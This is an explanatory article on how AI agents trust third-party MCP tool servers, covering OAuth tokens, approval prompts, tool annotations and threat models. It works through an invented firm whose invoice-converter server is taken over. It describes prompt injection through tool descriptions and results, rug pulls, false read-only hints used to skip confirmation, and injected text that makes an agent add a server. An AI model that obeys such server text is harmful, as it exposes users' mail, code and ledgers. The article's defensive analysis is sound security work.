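# Trust in third-party tool servers for AI agents: default trust, access tokens and threat models

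## Tool servers, registration and access tokens

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling other software. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or enter a payment in a ledger. The model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into an action and return the result. Often that program is a tool server, which runs on the user's machine or on the internet and offers tools to agents. Outsiders write and run many of these servers, and a server counts as third-party when neither the user nor the assistant's maker runs it. A user adds one to an assistant much like a browser extension. The server then describes its tools to the model, carries out the calls and often holds credentials for the user's accounts. Anyone who deploys such an agent has to decide how far to trust the server and assess what it could damage if its operator turned hostile or lost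 control of it.

Agents commonly connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), described it as the de facto standard, in use across business, finance, legal work and software development. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, its designers initially had in mind one application connecting to one process on the same computer. A server that an outside company runs for many customers over the internet needs logins and tokens that a single local process can do without.

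### Host, client and server

The host is the application that contains the model, connects to tool servers and controls which calls go through. Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code are hosts. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server, using the Model Context Protocol. *Architecture overview*, an introduction from the protocol's maintainers, gives the example of Visual Studio Code connecting to two servers, one for the error-tracking service Sentry and one for local files. The editor creates two clients, each with its own connection.

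The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most of the security duties to the host, which controls connections, handles user consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see the other servers. These principles limit what the host shares with servers but not the text that servers send back, and the host passes text from all its servers to the same model.

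A local server is a process that the client starts on the user's machine. The two exchange messages, one per line, over the process's standard input and output, as the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies. Unless someone confines the process, it can open the same files as any other program the user starts. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client sends all messages to it over HTTP at a single address. The operator can replace the server's code at any time without changing anything on the user's side.

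Local and remote servers exchange the same messages. The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, which the maintainers summarise in *Key Changes*, changed the form of those messages. Before the revision, client and server opened with a handshake and could keep a session open. Now every request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Published examples that start with an `initialize` message date from before the change.

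Registration means adding a tool server to a host, usually by entering a command to run (for a local server) or a web address (for a remote one). From then on, the host offers the server's tools to the model. This differs from client registration in OAuth, where a client obtains an identifier from a login service. OAuth is the standard most remote services use to grant programs access.

### A firm with three servers

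In this invented example, a small firm uses an assistant to handle supplier invoices, and its bookkeeper has registered three remote servers. The first gives access to the firm's mail, which contains 20,000 messages. The second belongs to a code-hosting service where the firm keeps 40 repositories (each a project's files and their history), and the task needs only the one that holds the billing scripts. The third is an outside vendor's invoice converter, which reads an invoice and posts the matching entry to the firm's accounting system. It holds an upstream credential for that system, meaning a tool server's own token or key for another service.

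For three months the converter works as advertised. In the fourth an attacker takes over the vendor's systems, and the server with them.

A tool server can realistically have access to 40 repositories for a task that needs one. The NSA found that users gave the server for GitHub, the largest code host, blanket access, so its tools could end up reading and writing in both private and public repositories.

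### One exchange, message by message

When the assistant starts work, its client requests a list of the converter's tools. The request is a few lines of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with the method name `tools/list`. The converter returns its tool definitions. The messages below follow the pattern in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omit the version and capability fields that every real request includes.

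```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "convert_invoice",
      "description": "Read an invoice and post it to the ledger",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "invoice_text": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["invoice_text"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
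  }
}
```

The vendor writes the whole tool definition, which consists of a name, a description, the input format and, optionally, annotations about how the tool behaves. The last two fields cover caching of the tool list. The client may treat the list as fresh for five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), and shared intermediaries may keep a copy.

The host now merges this definition with those from the mail and code-hosting servers into one list and puts the list into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Some hosts with many servers fetch definitions only as the need arises, but the model has to read a definition before it can use the tool. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to book this week's invoices. The model first calls a mail tool to find them. Then, having read the converter's description, it produces a call to `convert_invoice`. The host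 intercepts that output, picks the client that belongs to the converter, and the client sends this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "convert_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_text": "Invoice 1041, paper, 312.50 euros" }
  }
}
```

The host can stop a tool call after the model outputs it and before the client sends it. The maintainers recommend (SHOULD, in the specification) that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the arguments before the client sends them, so that data does not leak unnoticed. The protocol prescribes no particular user interface.

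The converter posts the entry and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Posted invoice 1041: 312.50 euros, office supplies"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host appends the text of the result to the model's context, and the model continues its task. If the call fails, the server sets `isError` to true and sends an explanation, which the host should pass to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. In both cases, the model reads text that the vendor's program produced.

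### How OAuth grants access

This exchange does not yet give the assistant permission to read the firm's mail. Before OAuth, a program that wanted to act on someone's account generally needed the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, described the problems with this: the program has to store the password, it gains far more access than it needs, and the owner can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that lets whoever presents it use a service within stated limits.

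OAuth involves four parties. The user owns the account. The client is the program that wants access. The authorization server is the login service that obtains the user's consent and issues tokens. The service, called the "resource server" in the standard, holds the data and accepts the tokens. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the customer's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor on which MCP builds, keeps the same roles. In MCP, the client inside the host is the OAuth client, and the tool server is the service.

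For the firm's mail, the steps in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* run as follows:

1. The assistant's client sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server. The refusal should also list the permissions the client will need.
2. The client opens the bookkeeper's browser at the authorization server. The web address it opens includes the permissions it wants and the server it wants them for.
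3. The bookkeeper logs in there, so the password never reaches the assistant, and approves or declines the request. This is the consent step.
4. After approval the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and, in the same request, proves that it is the program that began the process, which makes a stolen code useless to anyone else.
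5. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the mail server. The server checks the token and, if it is valid, answers.

A token's scope is the set of permissions it names, for instance `files:read` without `files:write`. Its audience is the service for which the authorization server issued it, and only that service should accept it. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines the parameter with which a client names that service in step 2. MCP's authorization rules have changed over successive revisions and now require clients to send this parameter. A correct audience does not narrow a token's scope. If the bookkeeper approves reading and sending for the whole mailbox, a correct audience keeps the code-hosting service from accepting the mail token, but the token still gives access to all 20,000 messages at the mail server.

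Tokens also expire. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol advised authorization servers to issue short-lived access tokens, because an attacker who finds one in a server's cache or logs can send requests that look legitimate. To spare the user a new login each time a token expires, the authorization server may issue a refresh token alongside the access token. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server and receives a new access token with the same or narrower scope. Access can therefore continue for months after the user approves it, without another consent screen.

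MCP makes this procedure optional. A remote server that supports authorization should follow it, while a local server should take its credentials from its environment, typically as a key in the settings the host uses to start it.

### The converter's second grant

The mail server needs only the client's token, because its own operator holds the data. The invoice converter also needs a second grant, because the ledger belongs to another company. In that second grant, the converter acts as the client instead of the server.

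| OAuth role | Assistant's access to the converter | Converter's access to the accounting system |
|---|---|---|
| User | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Client | The assistant's client for this server | The converter |
| Authorization server | The converter's login service | The accounting system's login service |
| Service | The converter | The accounting system |
| Keeper of the token | The assistant | The converter |

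The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how a server can obtain the second grant. On the first call to `convert_invoice`, the converter replies that it needs input and supplies a web address. The host shows the bookkeeper which site the address leads to and asks before opening it. The bookkeeper logs in at the accounting system and consents. The accounting system's authorization server then issues tokens to the converter, which stores them under the bookkeeper's identity for later calls. The assistant must never have access to these tokens. The specification also forbids the converter from forwarding the assistant's own token to the accounting system, a practice known as token passthrough.

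Keeping the accounting token away from the assistant prevents the token from leaking through the model's context or the host's logs. But the firm then has no copy of the token and cannot directly see how the converter uses it. The accounting system may log what the converter does, while the assistant has access only to the calls that pass through it.

### A text channel and a set of credentials

A registered server thus gains two separate things. One is a text channel to the model, made up of the server's tool definitions and results. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) trace the characteristic weakness of MCP to the fact that the model picks its tools by reading free text. Anyone who can write into a field that the model reads can therefore influence its choices without altering any program. Prompt injection is text that a model follows as if its user had written it. The channel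 also carries the firm's data to the server, in the arguments of each call.

The attacker who controls the vendor's systems in the fourth month also has the credentials, which work without a model. The attacker can present the accounting token while the assistant is switched off, and no confirmation prompt appears because no tool call takes place. How much the attacker can do depends on the scope that the bookkeeper approved on the first day.

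The converter has never held the firm's mail or code-hosting tokens, and a correct audience check would stop it from using its own token at either service. The model, however, can call the mail and code-hosting tools, which give access to 20,000 messages and 40 repositories, and it reads the converter's text in the same context. An attacker who controls the converter can already use its token to reach the ledger, but would have to influence the model through that text to reach the mail.

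A defence against one of these routes may not protect against the other. Narrowing the credential's scope at the accounting system doesn't stop the converter's descriptions from influencing the assistant, and a host that examines every tool call can't inspect the vendor's direct traffic with the accounting system. If the bookkeeper removes the converter from the assistant, its text no longer reaches the assistant, but the accounting credential remains on the vendor's machines and works until it expires or someone revokes it at the accounting system.

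## Why a registered server is trusted from then on

The bookkeeper approved the invoice converter once, on the day of registration. The attacker can benefit from that decision in the fourth month without anyone at the firm making a new mistake, because the assistant still offers the converter's tools to the model and the accounting system still accepts the converter's credential.

### Trusted and trustworthy

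In security engineering, a component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. Ross Anderson explains this distinction in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, with the example of an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on them, but is not trustworthy.

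A security policy is a short statement of what a system has to protect. The firm's policy might be that only genuine supplier invoices reach the ledger and that mail stays inside the firm. The converter can break this policy by posting false entries with its own credential, so the firm trusts it by Anderson's definition, even if no one there has thought about it.

Authentication establishes only which party is at the other end of a connection. When the client connects to the converter, the encrypted connection confirms that the server controls the vendor's web address, and this remains true after the attacker has taken over the vendor's systems. Approval records only that someone with authority said yes. Anderson distinguishes approved and insured systems from trusted ones, because people in companies may call a system "trusted" when they just mean that they won't be fired if it is hacked.

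### What the specification asks for and what clients do

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) uses "trusted" more loosely, for a server that the user or host has reason to rely on. It treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any of them. Users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it, and descriptions of a tool's behaviour count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The draft for the July 2026 revision kept this wording.

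These duties are weaker than they look, because the specification makes "must" binding only when it is capitalized, and the consent principles use lower case. The maintainers also acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, and recommend that implementors build robust consent flows. A related rule in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is binding. It says that clients MUST treat tool annotations, which are a server's statements about how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The rule does not specify how to determine which servers are trusted.

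In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported that most clients treat installation as the trust signal. These clients therefore treat a company's internal server and a stranger's server from the internet the same way. The binding rule on annotations from untrusted servers then applies to almost nothing, since clients only read annotations from servers that somebody installed.

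### The argument from installation

A host can act on this default without anyone stating the reasons for it. Spelled out, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The user chose the server.
2. Choosing a server implies having vetted it.
3. Vetting one of its tools covers all of them.
4. A server that was safe at registration stays safe.

A firm that wrote its own server, read all the code and runs a fixed version satisfies every premise. The bookkeeper's position is different.

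Often someone other than the user chose the server. In Visual Studio Code, a project folder can include a file that configures tool servers. The editor's security guide warns that these servers can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project. A developer who opens a colleague's project may therefore be running servers that the colleague picked. Anthropic lets an organisation's owner authorise a connector (a connection to an outside service) once for everyone, and staff inherit the access when they first log in. An administrator may well choose better than an employee would, but the employee's use of a server chosen this way is not evidence that the employee examined it.

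Choosing a server can also involve little vetting. In OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the user enters a name and a web address, configures the login and ticks a box labelled "I understand and want to continue" before ChatGPT presents the tools for review. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for vetting the server. VS Code more sensibly lets the user check a server's details before installing it. According to *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, a publisher can put an installation link on a website, and the link opens a details page. Installing still takes only a click or two. If the user supplies just a package name, VS Code can have a model write the configuration, which the user is then supposed to review.

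There is also little evidence for judging a remote server. The bookkeeper can look up the vendor and read the tool definitions, but the vendor wrote those definitions. The bookkeeper cannot see the code or how the vendor stores the accounting token, and it was the vendor's security that failed in the fourth month. Third-party review helps somewhat. OpenAI reviews the apps in its registry before release, and Anthropic maintains a directory of reviewed connectors. Other registries list servers without reviewing them, and a user can easily mistake a listing for an endorsement.

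Suppose the bookkeeper had examined `convert_invoice` and found nothing wrong with it. The same server might also offer a `delete_entry` tool, and hosts make it easy to approve both together. In VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, one checkbox marks all of a server's tools as trusted. Anthropic's developer platform requires approval for a server's tools by default, so that a tool added later does not run unnoticed, but one setting lifts the requirement for the whole server. A tool the vendor adds next month can then run before anyone at the firm knows about it. Checking each tool separately also has a limit, because whether a mail search tool is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do, and users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

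The last premise, that a safe server stays safe, conflicts with both the protocol, which allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and common practice. VS Code's sample command for a local browser server specifies the package's latest version, so a later start can run different code from what the user first approved. Rug pulls, which are harmful changes made after approval, exploit this gap. A host can narrow it, as ChatGPT does. After an administrator approves a server for a workspace, ChatGPT works from a frozen snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. New tools stay off until an administrator enables them, and Enterprise administrators see changes to existing tools side by side with the old version. The snapshot would not have helped the firm, though, because an attacker who controls the converter can leave the definition of `convert_invoice` unchanged and alter what the server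 does when the tool is called.

Registration shows that someone wanted the server's tools available to the model. It is weak evidence that the vendor was trustworthy on that day and no evidence that the vendor is trustworthy three months later. Registered servers stay trusted by default partly because each party passes responsibility to the next. The protocol cannot enforce consent, so its maintainers leave that to those who build hosts, who tell users to connect only servers they trust. The users have the least information of the three. A common protocol also makes servers easy to add, and vetting each one carefully would remove much of that convenience.

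### How hosts ask for approval and remember it

Trust at registration would matter less if someone reviewed each call before it was sent. Hosts do ask users to approve calls, but they also let users turn off these prompts.

Anthropic starts every tool in a custom connector without a setting, and Claude asks before using it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists choices ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", the last of which is available only to eligible apps or accounts. VS Code starts in a manual mode that requires confirmation for any action not already approved. For Cursor, another code editor, a user's feature request on its forum, *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, described a choice between confirming every call and allowing the tool permanently. It asked for an approval that would last for one chat.

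| Host | Narrower approvals | Widest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, custom connectors | Ask each time, always allow or block, tool by tool | Skip approvals for the whole connector |
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Always ask, allow reads, or allow low-risk actions | Allow all actions, for eligible apps or accounts |
| VS Code, Copilot sessions | One use, or a broader scope such as a tool or a server | Run every tool call without confirmation |
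| Cursor, as the forum user described it | One call | Allow the tool permanently |

A model may now decide whether to approve a tool call in the user's place. VS Code offers a mode in which a language model judges each call and passes on to the user only those it does not approve. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check was about to replace individual approvals by default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Such changes can alter the effect of older settings. Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, notes that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in auto mode. Likewise, in VS Code's Copilot sessions, a policy that makes a tool ineligible for automatic approval does not necessarily mean that a person reviews each call. Administrators who chose such settings to ensure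 human review may be getting less of it than they intended.

None of these settings affects the credentials. According to OpenAI, an app permission controls only when ChatGPT asks for approval, and users must disconnect an app to remove its access.

### Approval fatigue

Prompts also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully than others.

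Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared environment, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

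Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts, and the testers may have been careless because they had no projects of their own to lose. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people and can't show that any one person tired. I put more weight on the 17% than on the fall. Even near the start, roughly five out of six testers let the command through, so showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough.

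Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

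The unclear prompts matter more for tool servers than one would expect from the count. A prompt for a shell command shows the full command, but a prompt for `convert_invoice` shows the text of an invoice. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with it, because any misuse happens later on the vendor's machines.

A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a server deserves trust. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A host that trusted a server more after each of these approvals would be basing that trust on users' fatigue. Users do ask for fewer prompts, however. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user who approved every update to a project tracker asked for a way to allow such updates permanently.

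### Tool annotations

If people can't check every call, a host needs some way to pick out the calls that deserve attention. MCP's revision of 26 March 2025 introduced tool annotations for this purpose. A server can attach a display title and four hints to each tool:

| Hint | What it describes | Value if absent | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
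| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the cautious defaults assumes that a tool without annotations can make changes, including destructive ones, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

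While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it can't rely on. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, and especially those describing what a tool does. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server.

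The compromise works better for warnings than for reassurances. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the host loses little by believing it, since the only result is one more prompt. A hostile server would set `readOnlyHint: true`, because that value avoids a prompt. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers therefore consider this hint unusable from an untrusted server. A false title, at worst, displays a bad name.

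They also separate hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on a statement being true, a contract has to enforce it, for example through the authorization layer or the environment the tool runs in. Even if the converter's vendor had labelled a tool read-only, the tool could still have posted to the ledger unless its accounting token lacked write permission.

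Hosts differ in how much they rely on tool annotations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* respects `readOnlyHint` and treats tools without it as write actions, which require confirmation by default. A harmful tool falsely marked as read-only could therefore run without that confirmation. Under VS Code's current guidance, annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants", and server authors should not expect `readOnlyHint` to bypass approval. VS Code's older agent runtime, due for removal in February 2027, still takes the hint into account.

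Users have had little chance to use annotations. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or see annotations in approval prompts. The maintainers named GitHub's read-only mode as the nearest equivalent in production, and about 17% of users enable it. It is unclear how many of the others needed write access, but the figure suggests that only a minority of users will enable an optional restriction.

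Demand for more annotations comes mainly from enterprises, while developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations had counted six proposals for changes. Some would help a client detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, said of one early draft that it wasn't clear what a client would do differently on seeing the new annotations.

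### The comparison with ordinary software

There is a reasonable case for trusting a server once the user has installed it. People install phone apps, browser extensions and code packages in much the same way, with one decision at the start and automatic updates afterwards. An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, and its user would soon approve everything anyway. People may also pay more attention to one important decision than to a hundred small ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence of this, although people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. In many cases the server's operator already holds the data, so the firm's mail provider, for example, learns little from running a mail server for the assistant.

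The comparison works best for a local server at a fixed version, which is a program on the user's machine. It also fits the converter's accounting token fairly well, because firms routinely give online services such as payroll providers standing access to their accounts. They run much the same risk if one of those services is compromised, so the risk is familiar, though not necessarily small.

It fails for the text that a server sends to the model. An agent's model reads the converter's text when it decides how to use the mail and code-hosting tools, which other companies supply and the firm approved separately. A phone app that turns hostile can misuse the permissions the phone's owner gave it, but the phone's mail app does not read the hostile app's description to decide which messages to open.

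## What a threat model for tool servers has to state

The firm registered three servers without writing down what each could endanger. A threat model is a written record of what a system has to protect, against whom, and on what assumptions. Engineers use it to choose defences and to decide which attacks to leave to others.

### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model has five parts, shown here with the firm's own entries.

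| Part | What it states | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What has to stay secret, correct or available | Mail, repositories, the ledger, the accounting token, money |
| Adversaries | Who might attack, and what they can already do | Whoever controls the converter can send the assistant any text, keep every invoice and use the accounting token |
| Trust boundaries | Where data or commands pass between parties that do not fully trust each other | Between the converter and the host, and between the converter and the accounting system |
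| Assumptions | What the design relies on without checking | The host works as its maker describes, the operators of the other two servers are honest, and text can mislead the model |
| Exclusions | Which attacks someone else has to handle | A stolen laptop, or a hostile maker of the host |

The assumption that text can mislead the model matters most, because it means the mail and the repositories are at risk as well as the ledger.

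A threat model's exclusions determine who has to fix what. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a tool server for Vault, the company's store for passwords and keys. It describes rug pulls and hostile servers that override a trusted server's tools, but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model. That is reasonable, since HashiCorp does not make the model. But if the makers of the host and the model also exclude these weaknesses, nobody is protecting the firm using the server from a misled model.

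### Protecting the server and protecting the user

Writing about MCP security often merges two problems. One is keeping unauthorized clients away from a server. If the converter had no login, a stranger who found its web address could call `convert_invoice` and post entries to the firm's ledger. The other is protecting the user from the server itself, which a login doesn't do. In the fourth month, the converter's login still blocked strangers while the attacker worked from inside the vendor's systems.

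MCP launched without authorization rules, and those added since mostly deal with unauthorized clients. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes a framework based on OAuth 2.1, introduced in March 2025, and further changes in each later revision, several of them about how clients identify themselves to login services. Two of the additions do protect the user against a hostile party. Since June 2025, clients have had to name the service for which they want a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for other services. The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a reply. Neither rule limits what the converter can do with a token it properly holds.

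Internet scans measure how well servers keep strangers out. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers in one directory had no authentication. A late-April scan by the internet-mapping company Censys found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Some of these servers may not need a login because they have little to guard, such as a server that only returns public weather data. Others could give strangers access to private systems, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

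The scans also don't test whether a server's operator is honest. The invoice converter requires a login, so it would have counted among the well-protected servers in Aleinikov's figures even after the attacker took it over. The two problems are related, however, because an attacker who breaks into a poorly protected server can then use it against everyone who has registered it.

### What the protocol's maintainers have written

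The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* comes closest to a threat model in the strict sense, because it names a trust boundary and the party responsible for it. The boundary lies between a client and a local server, which may run with the same privileges as the client. The maintainers' software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build clients and servers, don't defend either side against the other. A malicious server can already run any code once someone has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it started.

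A fault that only lets one side of a local connection crash or hang the other doesn't qualify as a vulnerability unless an attacker can also reach it over a remote connection or use it to break out of a sandbox. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce that limit separately, since the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox".

This reasoning is sound, because no message format can restrict a program that already has access to the user's files. But the policy is meant for sorting bug reports about the specification and the official SDKs. It doesn't cover how a user should run a server that might be malicious, and it barely applies to the converter, which runs on the vendor's machines. An attacker there could misuse a valid accounting token without exploiting a flaw in any SDK.

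The Model Context Protocol maintainers' guidance on security best practices is longer and more practical. Eight of its eleven main entries concern OAuth, including servers that mishandle tokens and clients that request too many permissions. It treats hostile servers mainly as a danger to the client's software or the user's machine. During login, for example, a malicious server can supply web addresses that make the client send requests to machines inside the company's network. The guidance also says that a host that installs local servers with one click MUST show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's approval.

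None of the eleven entries covers the text a server sends to the model. A host could follow all of them and still let the converter's description influence how the model uses the mail tools.

The project has a Security Interest Group for questions that cross these lines. Its charter includes developing a shared view of MCP's attack surfaces, from admitting a server to auditing its calls. This view is meant to give individual proposals "a common frame of reference", which suggests that they don't yet have one. The group's remit also includes whether to treat a change to an approved server as an ordinary new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event. For the bookkeeper, the answer could determine whether the assistant carries on, displays a prompt or cuts off the converter.

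According to the Model Context Protocol charter, the group only examines threats and proposals and passes them to whichever group is responsible for them. Authorization, tool annotations, network transport and the server registry each belong to another group. This division makes sense for technical work, but a threat model has to cover all of these areas at once. The converter's attack, for example, involves at least the authorization rules and the tool definitions.

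### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

Leaving such assumptions unsettled can lead to disagreement, as it did over local servers in April 2026. A host starts a local server by running a command, and the official SDKs run whatever command the application gives them. If that command doesn't start a tool server, the SDK reports an error only after the command has run. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published by the software security company OX Security, describes this as a systemic vulnerability that affects up to 200,000 server instances.

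In tests, OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Nine of eleven server registries also accepted a malicious test entry.

The risk depends on who supplies the command. OX distinguishes between applications whose developers fix the command in the code, which is the intended use, and those that fill it in from user input. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, let people change its server settings without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the file that lists local servers, so injected text could make it add a server that would start without further action by the user.

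According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. It considered the launch mechanism a secure default and held developers responsible for checking their input. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reported that Anthropic did revise its security guidance to recommend using such connections "with caution". Other companies took similar positions. In flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of the vendors, Cursor replied that the behaviour is by design and that the user has to accept any edit to the settings file. Google said the problem in its command-line assistant was a known issue with no fix planned in the near term.

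OX suggested that developers could set up a list of permitted commands for users to choose from, or could be required to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode" before an application can run arbitrary commands. According to SecurityWeek, OX also called for sandboxing commands at the protocol level and for verification standards for server marketplaces.

Anthropic has the better argument about the mechanism itself. A function for starting programs has to start programs, and people who edit the settings on their own computers gain no new power. The argument fails when someone else supplies the command, as happened with LangFlow and Windsurf. SecurityWeek thought it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and noted that GitHub had withstood OX's tests. But it also saw the number of successful attacks as evidence that many developers don't manage this safely.

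The "dangerous mode" switch would have been easy to add and would have shown developers the risk they were accepting. A list of permitted commands helps only if it also specifies their arguments. OX Security's researchers found that Flowise, another affected project, already restricted which programs could run, but they bypassed the restriction by using an option of a permitted program. The figure of 200,000 is best read as an upper bound, because an attacker needs some way to influence the launch command or persuade a user to install a malicious server.

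The two companies made different assumptions about who writes the launch command. If the SDKs' assumption had been stated prominently from the start, the developers of each affected project could have checked whether it held for them.

### Lists of attacks and what they leave open

Organisations outside the project have published much longer documents. In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA advises organisations to place agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, and to treat a tool's output as untrusted even when they have vetted the tool. It also warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or data access without another approval.

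The guidance is less specific about the adversary. Its "malicious actor" may be a stranger on the network, the operator of a hostile server or someone who wrote a poisoned document, and the advice doesn't work equally well against all of them. For example, the NSA recommends signing messages so that nobody can alter or replay them, but an attacker who had taken over the converter could probably sign messages with the vendor's own key.

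The NSA also recommends a local server for private data. This keeps invoices away from a vendor that might read them, but it puts the vendor's code on the firm's machine, where it may run with the user's privileges. If that code is malicious, a local server without the sandbox that the same guidance recommends would leave the firm worse off than a remote one.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories. CoSAI considers some of them, such as tool poisoning, specific to MCP. Others are familiar threats that MCP changes or amplifies, and the largest group consists of conventional weaknesses such as stolen credentials. CoSAI argues that older frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, whereas MCP puts a language model at the centre of security decisions.

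CoSAI's list describes trust boundaries more fully than most. It distinguishes servers on the user's own machine, hosted servers with a single customer and hosted servers that many customers share, and gives each its own threat model. The converter is a shared server, so the firm has to consider the vendor's other customers as well as the vendor. Who wrote the code and what it can reach also matter. CoSAI's threat categories describe what fails, such as access control or logging. A security team can use them as a checklist, but still has to work out who could cause each failure.

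OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common web security risks, has a shorter document in beta testing, the *MCP Top 10*. It lists mishandled tokens and exposed secrets first, permissions that grow over time second, and tool poisoning third. The remaining entries include command injection, weak authentication, missing logs and servers that run without the organisation's knowledge. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, a framework derived from the list, attaches 30 controls to the ten risks.

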